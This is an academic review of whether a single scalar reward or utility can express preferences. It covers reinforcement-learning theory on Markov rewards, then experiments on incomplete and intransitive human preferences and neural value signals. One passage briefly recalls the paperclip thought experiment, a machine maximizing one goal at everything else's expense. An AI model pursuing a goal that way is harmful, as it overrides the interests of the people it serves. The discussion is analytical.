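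Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. For example, suppose a trader wants a machine to promise goods on Monday and deliver them on Tuesday, but to keep the goods if it made no promise. Rewarding both actions is enough to make promising and then delivering the best policy. But in complex environments training usually falls short of the optimum, and a machine that has learned to deliver but sometimes fails to promise will give away goods the trader wanted to keep. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward function to rank all policies correctly.

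### What the extra memory costs

Recording whether a single promise was made doubles the number of states in which the goods are in the warehouse. Recording thirty independent promises multiplies it by $2^{30}$, or more than a billion. If any detail of the past could matter, the state has to contain the whole history. With ten situations and four actions, there are 40 possibilities at each step, so there are $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, possible histories of twenty steps. A learner that treats each history as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice, so it can't learn from repetition.

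For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general. Bowling and colleagues add that a reward that needs complete memory may be impossible for any agent or outside observer with limited resources to compute.

Full histories are still useful for theory. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences over them so that the same plan can have different values after a traumatic past and an elating one. But such preferences are hard to learn from data because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out about utilities over entire histories, too many of them fit the same choices.

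The usual solution is to remember only the relevant history. The trader needs to remember her open promises, but not what she had for lunch. Reward machines do this with small finite-state machines that track relevant events, but someone has to know in advance which events are relevant. The problem is less severe in training from human feedback, because the reward model scores an answer with the whole conversation as input. It can penalize an answer that breaks a promise made three messages earlier, but it can't account for promises from previous conversations unless they appear in the text.

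### Tasks for which no reward exists

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who has a task in mind and wants to convey it to a learning agent through rewards. The task can take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy;
- a partial ordering of policies, for instance into great ones, good ones and ones to avoid;
- a partial ordering of courses of events of a fixed length, such as preferring to reach a goal safely within thirty steps.

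For each form, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one kind of counterexample, the right action in one state depends on the action taken in another. Take a person who wants exactly one coffee a day, at breakfast or at lunch, and drinks tea at the other meal. Let $b_c$ and $b_t$ be the rewards for coffee and tea at breakfast, and $l_c$ and $l_t$ the rewards at lunch. Then

$$(b_c + \gamma l_t) + (b_t + \gamma l_c) = (b_c + \gamma l_c) + (b_t + \gamma l_t).$$

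The left side adds the values of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the values of the two unacceptable ones, two coffees and no coffee. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than the unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom. As with the promise, adding a little memory to the state fixes the problem. At lunch, the state only has to record what the person drank at breakfast.

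Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction, no matter which. If the state contains only the agent's position, no reward function can rank the four straight-line policies above all the others.

Their remaining kind of counterexample involves states that the agent never reaches. Suppose an employer prefers a guard who would refuse a bribe to one who would accept it, but nobody ever offers either of them a bribe. The two guards behave identically, so any rewards for what they do will add up to the same total. Memory can't help, because both guards produce the same histories. Bowling and colleagues define goals over histories, so they exclude such preferences by assumption. Anyone who cares about character for its own sake will find this assumption too strong.

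Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe" policies, which differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one action.
2. For every policy on either list, compute how often it is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
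3. Search for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value lower by at least some margin, and make this margin as large as possible.
4. If the largest margin is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward fits.

Finding a suitable reward for a task is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If the designer may use only a limited set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

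To find out how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Reward functions could express more tasks when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than the others, without having to tie with each other. The experiment shows that counterexamples are easy to find, but random sets of policies are a poor guide to how often reward functions would fail to express the tasks people actually want.

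Abel and colleagues count a reward function as correct for a partial ordering if it agrees with every comparison in the ordering. Where the ordering has no comparison, the reward function may rank the pair either way. Partial orderings therefore seem to leave room for preferential gaps, but the reward function satisfies the designer's stated preferences by filling those gaps in.

### Aims with different discount rates

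In the examples so far, the designer left something relevant out of the state. Pitis found that rewards can also lose the Markov property when someone combines aims that discount the future at different rates, even if each aim has a Markov reward on its own.

His example is a person who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3. Play has a discount of 0.5 per day, so future play counts for little, while work has a discount of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

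| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers and puts off work again. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, meaning that the preferences a person holds today about tomorrow's choices match the ones they will hold tomorrow. He also assumes that two plans are equally good overall if they are equally good for every separate aim. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. Dynamic consistency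 requires the combined discount to equal the discount of each aim in the sum, which is impossible if the aims have different discounts.

Letting the weights depend on the past avoids this problem. After the first day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. On the second day, playing once more and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$. Working from that day on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, so the person starts work as planned. This adds only one number per aim to the state, which is far less to store than the history.

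The person then follows the first day's preferences forever. Pitis is wary of this because people change, and he sees no reason why later selves, or later generations, should be bound by the first. He proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually. In a version of the example where the person comes to value an occasional day off, a fairly slow fade produces one day of play, fourteen of work, and then a day of play every ten days. Under the first day's preferences, this plan is worth only slightly less, 3.105 instead of 3.2, but the result is no longer fully consistent over time. A person who thinks each day's choices should follow that day's preferences could reject dynamic consistency from the start, and therefore also the proof, which assumes it.

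### Risk, safety limits and fairness

Memory also lets a reward function express one common form of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average. A utility function can represent this preference by growing more slowly as the total rises. If utility is the square root of the total, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

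Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov reward functions rank every conceivable infinite sequence of events in the same order, their totals differ only in unit and zero point, as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5. The designer therefore can't flatten the scale while keeping the order. For example, if utility is the square root of the total, gaining 5 is worth 2.24 to someone who has nothing and 0.93 to someone who already has 5, so the reward for the same step depends on the total so far. A step reward works again if the state includes the running total.

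Bowling and colleagues discuss a different model of caution, which subtracts a penalty for variance from the average. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1. This policy requires memory, and they classify the case as a violation of their fifth axiom. Memory is enough to make the policy optimal, but it doesn't turn the penalty into an expected utility. A certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0, so independence requires a coin flip between 1 and 0 to score higher than a certain 0 too. The coin flip scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, which is lower. Maximizing the average of a reward always satisfies independence, however much the state records, so no reward can reproduce these scores.

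Limits on average risk fail in the same way. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose the budget is an average risk of 1% a day. A safer patch yields 8 units of food at a risk of 1%, a dangerous patch yields 20 units at 2%, and staying home yields nothing at no risk. Visiting the dangerous patch every day would exceed the budget, but an animal that flips a coin each day between that patch and home averages 10 units at a risk of exactly 1%, the most food it can get within the budget.

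No single reward function makes this coin flip the only optimal policy. If randomizing between two options is optimal, each option is also optimal by itself, so going to the dangerous patch every day would be optimal too. Adding a penalty for death doesn't change this. If the penalty is 1,000 units of food, the dangerous patch and staying home are equally good. With a slightly smaller penalty, the animal should go to the dangerous patch every day, and with a larger one it should always stay home.

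A defender of the single scale can reply that the budget was a crude rule, and that a rational animal would weigh food against danger directly. This is a reasonable defence of independence as an ideal, but it's less convincing as a description of people, who set such limits all the time.

Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes maximizing the lowest of the rewards, as well as lexicographic goals, which give one reward absolute priority over another. For example, suppose a water authority serves two villages and can give them 10 and 0 units of water, 0 and 10, or 4 each. An authority that cares most about the worse-off village picks the plan that gives each village 4. But no weighted sum with positive weights ranks that plan first,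 because one of the unequal plans always scores higher.

Memory helps here only if the authority takes the minimum before averaging over outcomes. Suppose it first averages each village's supply and then maximizes the lower average. A coin flip between the lopsided plans then scores 5 and beats the compromise, although each lopsided plan scores 0 by itself. This violates independence, so no step reward can express the preferences, even with memory. Now suppose it finds the lower supply in each outcome and maximizes the average of that. The coin flip then scores 0, the preferences satisfy all four axioms, and a step reward can express them if the state records both villages' running totals.

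Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize entering them. But that list depends on the environment, and no ordinary reward function expresses the task in every environment. Adding a record of the past doesn't help, because it contains only what happened, not what was possible. Skalse and Abate express modal tasks by letting the reward depend on the layout of the environment as well as on the state and action. This reward is still one number per step, so the limitation doesn't come from using a single number.

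A single number cannot represent preferential gaps. Recording more in the state doesn't help with the person who can't rank law against music, because any two reward totals can still be ranked. Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails for living things because evolution produces organisms as different as grass and grasshoppers, which nobody can rank on one scale. But the difficulty of ranking organisms doesn't show that any organism has a gap in its own preferences. They are more persuasive when they concede that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out scalar reward. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances.

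### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton coauthored, proposes that intelligence and related abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment. The reward can be simple. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. This claim is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't require any reward to capture what humans want, since many different rewards would call for similar abilities.

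Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because the two papers use different definitions. In Silver and colleagues' framework, the environment that produces the reward can depend on everything that has happened, so it can keep the running total that risk aversion requires. Their claim about multiple objectives is limited to weighted combinations, which are the case that a Markov reward can handle.

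Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) summarize their 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*. They argue that weighted sums rule out some solutions an agent might need, and they recommend vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. A fixed weighting also makes the agent inflexible. If a household starts to care more about quiet than about clean floors, a robot with a single reward has to learn its job again, whereas a robot with separate rewards for quiet and cleanliness may already have a suitable policy. Silver and colleagues had treated learning with several objectives as a special case of maximizing reward, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one component.

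Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have several drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. This is weak evidence by itself, for the reason Hamidi and Deacon give. Their argument about safety is stronger. The pebble collector closely resembles the machine in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make paperclips and does so at the expense of everything else. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that even if a scalar reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it is not enough to make that intelligence safe or ethical. Silver and colleagues never claimed that it was, so the two papers are compatible on this point.

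Vector rewards don't remove the single number altogether either. An agent with a score for each objective still needs a rule for choosing between options, and Vamplew and colleagues usually describe that rule as a utility function. The agent can then pursue goals that no weighted sum expresses, but it still ranks every pair of options. Their proposal that an agent learn the best policy for every possible utility function and let a person pick one, possibly adjusting the function after reviewing the results, comes closer to allowing for preferential gaps. A person who can't rank two of these policies can still pick one, but if the agent then updates its utility function to fit that choice, it will treat an arbitrary pick as a preference.

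## Laboratory experiments on whether people can rank their options

Most experiments on choice also treat an arbitrary pick as a preference. People have to choose one of two options even if they can't rank them, so their answers can't reveal a preferential gap. Repeating the question helps only a little, because a person who picks the same option six times out of ten may be unable to rank the two, but may also be indifferent, careless or changing their mind.

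One way around this is to let people postpone the choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer. People could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both options open for a week, and both commitments came with slightly larger prizes. Some people kept their options open anyway, as the small-improvement argument would predict for someone who can't rank the two options. But someone who expects to know their preferences better in a week also has a reason to wait. Later experiments try to rule out explanations like this one.

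### Unsure of the odds or unsure of the aim

People may fail to rank two gambles because their beliefs or their tastes are imprecise. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone choosing between insurance policies, who may not know how likely they are to fall ill (imprecise beliefs) or how much risk they are willing to bear (imprecise tastes).

Economists represent imprecise beliefs by a set $\Pi$ of probabilities and imprecise tastes by a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions. The person ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$ only if every combination agrees:

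$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(B)] \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If each set has one member, this is ordinary expected utility. Two gambles from Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment illustrate the difference. Both depend on whether a dictionary's word of the day will be a verb. The first pays $9 if it isn't and $11 if it is, and the second pays $14 if it isn't and $2 if it is. If the chance of a verb is one third, the second gamble has the higher average payoff, $10 against $9.67. If the chance is one half, the first does, $10 against $8. Someone who considers both probabilities reasonable can't rank the gambles by their averages. Someone who is sure the chance is one third may still be unable to rank them, if they can't decide whether an extra 33 cents on average is worth the risk of getting only $2.

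Imprecise tastes, unlike imprecise beliefs, resemble the difficulty of choosing between law and music. A person with imprecise beliefs may know exactly what they want and could have a utility function over outcomes. Experiments on beliefs can still show that people lack the complete ranking of uncertain options that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

### An urn with unknown contents

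Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, studied beliefs by offering 55 people, mostly students at Maastricht University, a prize of 15 euros for drawing a ball of their chosen colour. In each of 21 decisions, participants chose between an urn with a known mix of 100 red and black balls and an urn whose mix nobody in the room knew. The known mix went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Participants could also choose a middle option, which let a fair random device pick the urn. One decision, drawn at random, determined the payment.

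Each step changes the known urn's chance of winning by five percentage points, so the list works like a series of small improvements. Someone who considers the unknown urn exactly as good as a 40% chance should take the known urn at 45% and the unknown one at 35%, so they can be indifferent in at most one row. Yet 48% of participants chose the middle option at least twice, usually in neighbouring rows. This figure covers only 35 people, because Cettolin and Riedl left out those who had made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain prize. They report similar results with everyone included.

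Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for repeatedly choosing the middle option, because when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a certain 7.50 euros, 90% of a new group chose that option no more than once. But some people with complete preferences may strictly prefer the random device to either urn, because mixing the unknown urn with a known one reduces their dependence on odds they can't judge.

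Cettolin and Riedl ran another experiment that put a small price on mixing, to separate these people from those who can't rank the urns. A person who strictly prefers the mixture should be willing to pay something for it, but a person who mixes only to avoid choosing has no reason to pay. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports that about half of the repeated mixers behaved as if their preferences were incomplete. About a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants were repeated mixers, so the clear cases of incomplete preferences make up roughly a quarter of the whole group. Even that may be too high, because someone who likes randomizing only slightly would also refuse to pay.

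### Betting on the larger shape

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found a test that doesn't need a fee. In an online experiment, they showed 218 students at the University of Toronto 12 pairs of shapes and let them bet on which shape had the larger area. One answer, drawn at random, determined whether a student won 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers winning to not winning, so any difficulty in ranking the bets had to come from beliefs. For each pair, students answered three questions:

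1. How high would the chance of winning in a lottery have to be before you preferred it to a bet on the left shape? Students could give one number or an interval. For any lottery inside the interval, they received either the bet or the lottery, with equal chances.
2. The same question for the right shape.
3. Which shape do you want to bet on? Students could pick one or let chance decide, at any odds they liked.

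A student who is 60% sure that the left shape is larger should answer 60% and 40%, then bet on the left. An interval is a sign of uncertainty, but a student who has complete preferences and likes mixtures could also give one. Halevy and colleagues therefore worked out what such preferences allow.

Take a student who gives the interval from 45% to 55% for both shapes. When the alternative was a 55% lottery, this student chose a coin flip between that lottery and a bet on the left shape. If the student's preferences are complete, the coin flip must be at least as good for them as the lottery. The same is true of the coin flip involving the right shape. Now toss another coin to decide between these two coin flips. The general theory of a taste for mixing assumes convexity, which means that mixing two options never produces something worse than an option that neither of them is worse than. So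 the combination should also be at least as good as the 55% lottery. But half the time it gives a random bet on left or right, which wins exactly half the time, and otherwise it gives the 55% lottery. Its overall chance of winning is

$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.525.$$

The student would have to consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance. If $u_L$ and $u_R$ are the upper ends of the two intervals, complete and convex preferences require

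$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{u_L + u_R}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ge \min(u_L, u_R).$$

A student with a preferential gap avoids the contradiction. They chose the coin flip over the lottery without ranking the coin flip at least as high as the lottery, so we can't infer anything about the combination from that choice.

The third question also tests whether students' preferences are complete. Someone who mixes the bet on the right shape with a 45% lottery, when they could have the bet alone, should be even more willing to mix it with a 50% chance. They can do that by betting on the right shape with a probability of 75% and on the left with 25%, since a coin flip between left and right has a 50% chance of winning whichever shape wins. A student with complete preferences who accepted the first mixture should therefore not bet only on the right shape.

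In 53% of rounds, students answered as if they had one definite probability in mind. They gave at least one interval in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those, or about one in six of all rounds, their answers were incompatible with any complete and convex preferences. Most students (73%) gave such incompatible answers at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds. A narrower class of theories, which includes the most common models of people who consider several probabilities at once, failed to fit the answers in 90% of the rounds with an interval.

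Most failures at the broad standard came from mismatches between the third question and the other two. Only 18% of interval rounds failed the test on the upper ends alone. Halevy and colleagues give reasons to doubt that carelessness explains most of the mismatches. Among students who got at least four of five comprehension questions right on the first attempt, 63% still gave incompatible answers at some point. Students also took longer over these rounds, a median of 40 seconds against 35.

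The effort of gathering information doesn't explain the intervals either. In models where people study the shapes until further study isn't worthwhile, they almost always end up preferring one bet. They may prefer the wrong one, but they have no reason to ask for a coin flip.

The most telling comparison is between a pair of squares, which students could compare by side length, and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, which differed in both height and width. Students picked the larger shape 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But they answered 50% for both bets, which expresses indifference, in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave intervals in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% with rectangles, and incompatible answers in 19% and 28%. Having to weigh two dimensions made people less able to rank the bets, even though it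 barely affected their accuracy.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 Americans online and asked them directly how they ranked 25 gambles on the word of the day against each of two reference gambles. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. In another part of the experiment, they had to choose one gamble from each of the same pairs.

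If a coin flip decided people's payment whenever they said they didn't know, those who like randomizing would again have a reason to give that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose for them between two other gambles. The algorithm would ignore any pair they said they couldn't rank. One participant in ten received a bonus, which averaged $12.10. This design gives people a reason to answer honestly, but it doesn't prove that honesty is always the best strategy, because participants knew little about how the algorithm worked.

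Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Participants gave this answer in about 3% of all comparisons, and those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 on average. They seem to have understood how it differed from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

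Imprecise beliefs mattered little. About half of the participants were unsure of the chance of a verb. Of these, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from people's tastes for risk.

The paper reports that 98% of participants had incomplete preferences if indirect signs are counted. The indirect sign is a reversal, where a person states a firm preference when free not to, then makes the opposite choice when forced to choose. People reversed 14% of their firm preferences. But each participant gave about 45 firm answers, so at that rate random slips alone would produce at least one reversal in nearly everyone. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many people have incomplete preferences.

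The pattern of reversals is better evidence. The pairs that some people said they couldn't rank were largely the same pairs on which others reversed themselves, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Noise around a single scale would also cause more reversals on pairs nearly equal in value, but it doesn't explain as easily why people said "I don't know" about gambles whose payoffs were far from the reference gamble's and expressed indifference about closer ones.

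Forcing people to choose also made them less consistent. Transitivity failed in 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people gave when all four answers were available. Counting violations that involved indifference raised the 1.7% to 3.3%.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions. This supports using a single number for small gambles, but not for a choice between political freedom and material security. The gambles paid known amounts of one good, money, whereas freedom and security are very different goods that few people have ever had to trade for each other. The results with rectangles and distant gambles suggest that gaps in people's rankings become more common as options differ in more ways. These experiments did not measure how common the gaps are when values such as freedom and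 security conflict.

### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues used ordinary goods instead of gambles, so people's tastes for different qualities could affect their choices. They showed students at the University of St Andrews 26 menus of two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. For example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand. Half of the students had to choose a headset from every menu, while the others could answer "I'm not choosing now".

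At the end, the computer drew one menu for each student, who then had to make a final choice from it. One student in four received the headset. Postponing the choice cost these winners £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and switching from an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. About a third of the students who could postpone did so at least once, and these students postponed on average for nearly half of the menus.

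The two experiments included 282 students in total. Among those who could defer, 71% made choices without any cycles or reversals, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated random choices from the same menus and subtracted the share of simulated people who were consistent by chance. This left 61% and 57%, reducing the difference from 14 percentage points to 4.

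A personality questionnaire provides stronger evidence that forcing people to choose affects their consistency. Among the most indecisive third of students, 47% of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. Being forced to choose seems to have made indecisive students less consistent, with almost no effect on decisive ones. A separate experiment with lotteries found no significant difference in consistency between the forced and unforced groups as a whole.

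Deferring could also be a way to buy information. In the first experiment, students could try out the headsets on their menu before the final choice, which may well be worth £1. In the second, students learned nothing new by waiting but deferred about as often. But the fee was also half as large, so we can't tell from the comparison how much students valued the information.

### Practice, indifference and a taste for chance

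People may also have a ranking but need practice to apply it. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. Participants saw the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, could avoid choosing at a small expected cost, and received no feedback. In the last round, 57.5% chose as if they were maximizing an ordinal utility function, nearly twice the share in the first round. The share whose choices fitted expected utility also nearly doubled, to 40%.

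A single session can therefore overstate how inconsistent people are. But in the last round, 42.5% of participants still made choices that didn't fit any strict ranking, and avoidance, though rare, was about as common as at the start. Participants may have become more consistent because they discovered a ranking they already had, or because they settled on a rule for lotteries they couldn't rank and stuck to it.

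Indifference is another rival explanation for inconsistent choices. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 students select as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. The choices of 72% came close to maximizing a utility function, by a loose standard that allowed up to 15 of a student's 50 choices not to fit. Of these students, 83% were indifferent between at least two different pairs. However, students who couldn't rank the cards had no way to say so. They might have selected several pairs for that reason, and the analysis would then have classified their inability to rank the cards as indifference.

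A preference for randomizing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Indifference explained 32% of the rounds in which students in the shapes experiment let chance decide which shape to bet on. Complete preferences that include a liking for randomizing could explain another 38%, and the remaining 30% fitted neither explanation. Halevy and colleagues regard this 30% as a lower bound on incompleteness, since a person with incomplete preferences can also give answers that happen to fit a complete ranking.

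Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) offered people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained why their choices varied. People randomized more when prominent features of the lotteries conflicted, such as when one lottery had a better chance of a very high prize and the other had a lower risk of a very bad outcome. A preferential gap would produce this pattern, but Manghi and colleagues see the randomizing as partly strategic, because people who focused on high stakes did it more. On either account, the variation is not just error in reading one fixed scale.

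Allowing for gaps in people's preferences also makes the theory harder to test against their choices. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) show that checking whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard when the researcher can't control which menus people face, as with most records of real purchases. This difficulty doesn't arise if preferences are assumed to be complete.

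### Preferences that run in circles

Circular preferences also rule out a utility function. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce such cycles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that people may compare only the prizes and choose the larger one. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles is obvious, so people may choose the last for its better odds.

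Tversky reported that some people's preferences were systematically intransitive, meaning that they preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) recounts that this conclusion remained controversial because Tversky's statistical analysis didn't allow different participants to have different true rankings. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking.

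Because people change their minds, their choices pooled over many days can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive every day, just as pooled votes can. For example, someone might rank three gambles in the order A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over many days, this person would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. No single lasting utility function can represent these preferences, because each day's ranking needs its own.

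Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles with lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 |

All three lotteries pay $5 on average. If each lottery is drawn separately, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people choices from 11 sets of three lotteries built on this principle and found cycles even after considering whether transitive preferences with random errors could explain them. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum reanalysed the data with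 a model that estimates a separate error rate for each choice, and found small but significant violations of transitivity in four of the 11 sets.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people each choice 60 times over 30 sessions, enough to estimate each person's error rates separately. Although the lotteries were designed to produce cycles, most participants had transitive preferences. One showed the predicted cycle, and six others were intransitive in at least one set of lotteries for at least part of the time. Most of these seven people did not show cycles consistently.

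## Evidence from psychology and neuroscience for a common scale of value

Most of Birnbaum's participants made transitive choices, so a utility function could describe what they chose, but that doesn't mean they had anything like a utility function in their heads. The economist Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player who may know no geometry but shoots as if he had mastered it.

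Many neuroscientists make the stronger claim that the brain gives each option a value and compares the values. They call the scale of these values a common currency, because people would use it to compare unlike goods such as food, money and safety. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the claim and defines the currency as a single continuous dimension for the overall goodness or badness of options. The dimension has to represent how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. Sripada treats the common currency view as an empirical claim that could prove false, and allows for exceptions.

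### The case for a common currency

Part of Sripada's case comes from reinforcement learning. Many of its algorithms estimate the total future reward from each action, adding up rewards from sources as different as food and safety. Models of this type help explain how people direct their attention, choose actions and update their working memory, which suggests that the brain keeps similar totals.

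Brain imaging also suggests a common scale of value. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of what a person is offered. This happens with food, money, attractive faces and consumer goods, and the activity predicts the rates at which people trade some of them for each other.

Sripada also appeals to models of choices between options with several attributes, such as cars that differ in cost, safety and style. The models explain both what people choose and how long they take. They assume that people can judge how much better one car is than another on each attribute and add up the results. The models' success supports a common scale only to the extent that models without this assumption do worse.

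The remaining argument is that it is hard to see how people could make so many trade-offs without a common scale. Someone comparing 20 goods needs 20 numbers if each good has a value, but 190 if each pair has its own exchange rate. If one food stops being nourishing, they have to update one value rather than 19 exchange rates. This is a good reason to expect a common scale to be useful, but people might also get by with rough shortcuts that need neither set of numbers.

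### Bidding for snacks and bundles

Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, tested whether the brain uses the same scale for single goods and for pairs. They scanned 14 people, who each made more than 900 choices over three separate days. Before each scan, participants bid up to $20 for food, for goods such as phone chargers and books, and for pairs of these items. The experimenters compared any bid selected for payment with a random price. A participant who had bid at least that price got the goods and paid the price, not the bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the goods were worth to them. In the scanner, participants chose between a single item and a sum of money equal to their median bid for single items, or between a pair and their median bid for pairs.

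People usually valued pairs at less than the sum of their parts. The best-fitting linear formula was

$$v_{\text{pair}} = 0.83 + 0.73\,v_1 + 0.73\,v_2,$$

so two items worth $4 each were worth about $6.67 together.

Cross and colleagues then trained a program to predict bids from patterns of brain activity. In several parts of the prefrontal cortex, a program trained only on single items could also predict bids for pairs, and one trained only on pairs could predict bids for single items, as expected if the brain uses the same code for both. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched an item's value relative to other single items, and a pair's value relative to other pairs, better than it matched the dollar amounts. A $4 item would therefore produce a stronger signal than a $4 pair, because $4 is above average for an item but below average for a pair. Since items and pairs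 appeared in random order, the brain must switch between these scales immediately.

Cross and colleagues conclude that the code for value is general but that its scale depends on context. This is a problem for the common currency view, because a scale whose units differ between items and pairs can't be used to compare an item with a pair. However, participants never had to make that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the brain would use one fixed scale if they did.

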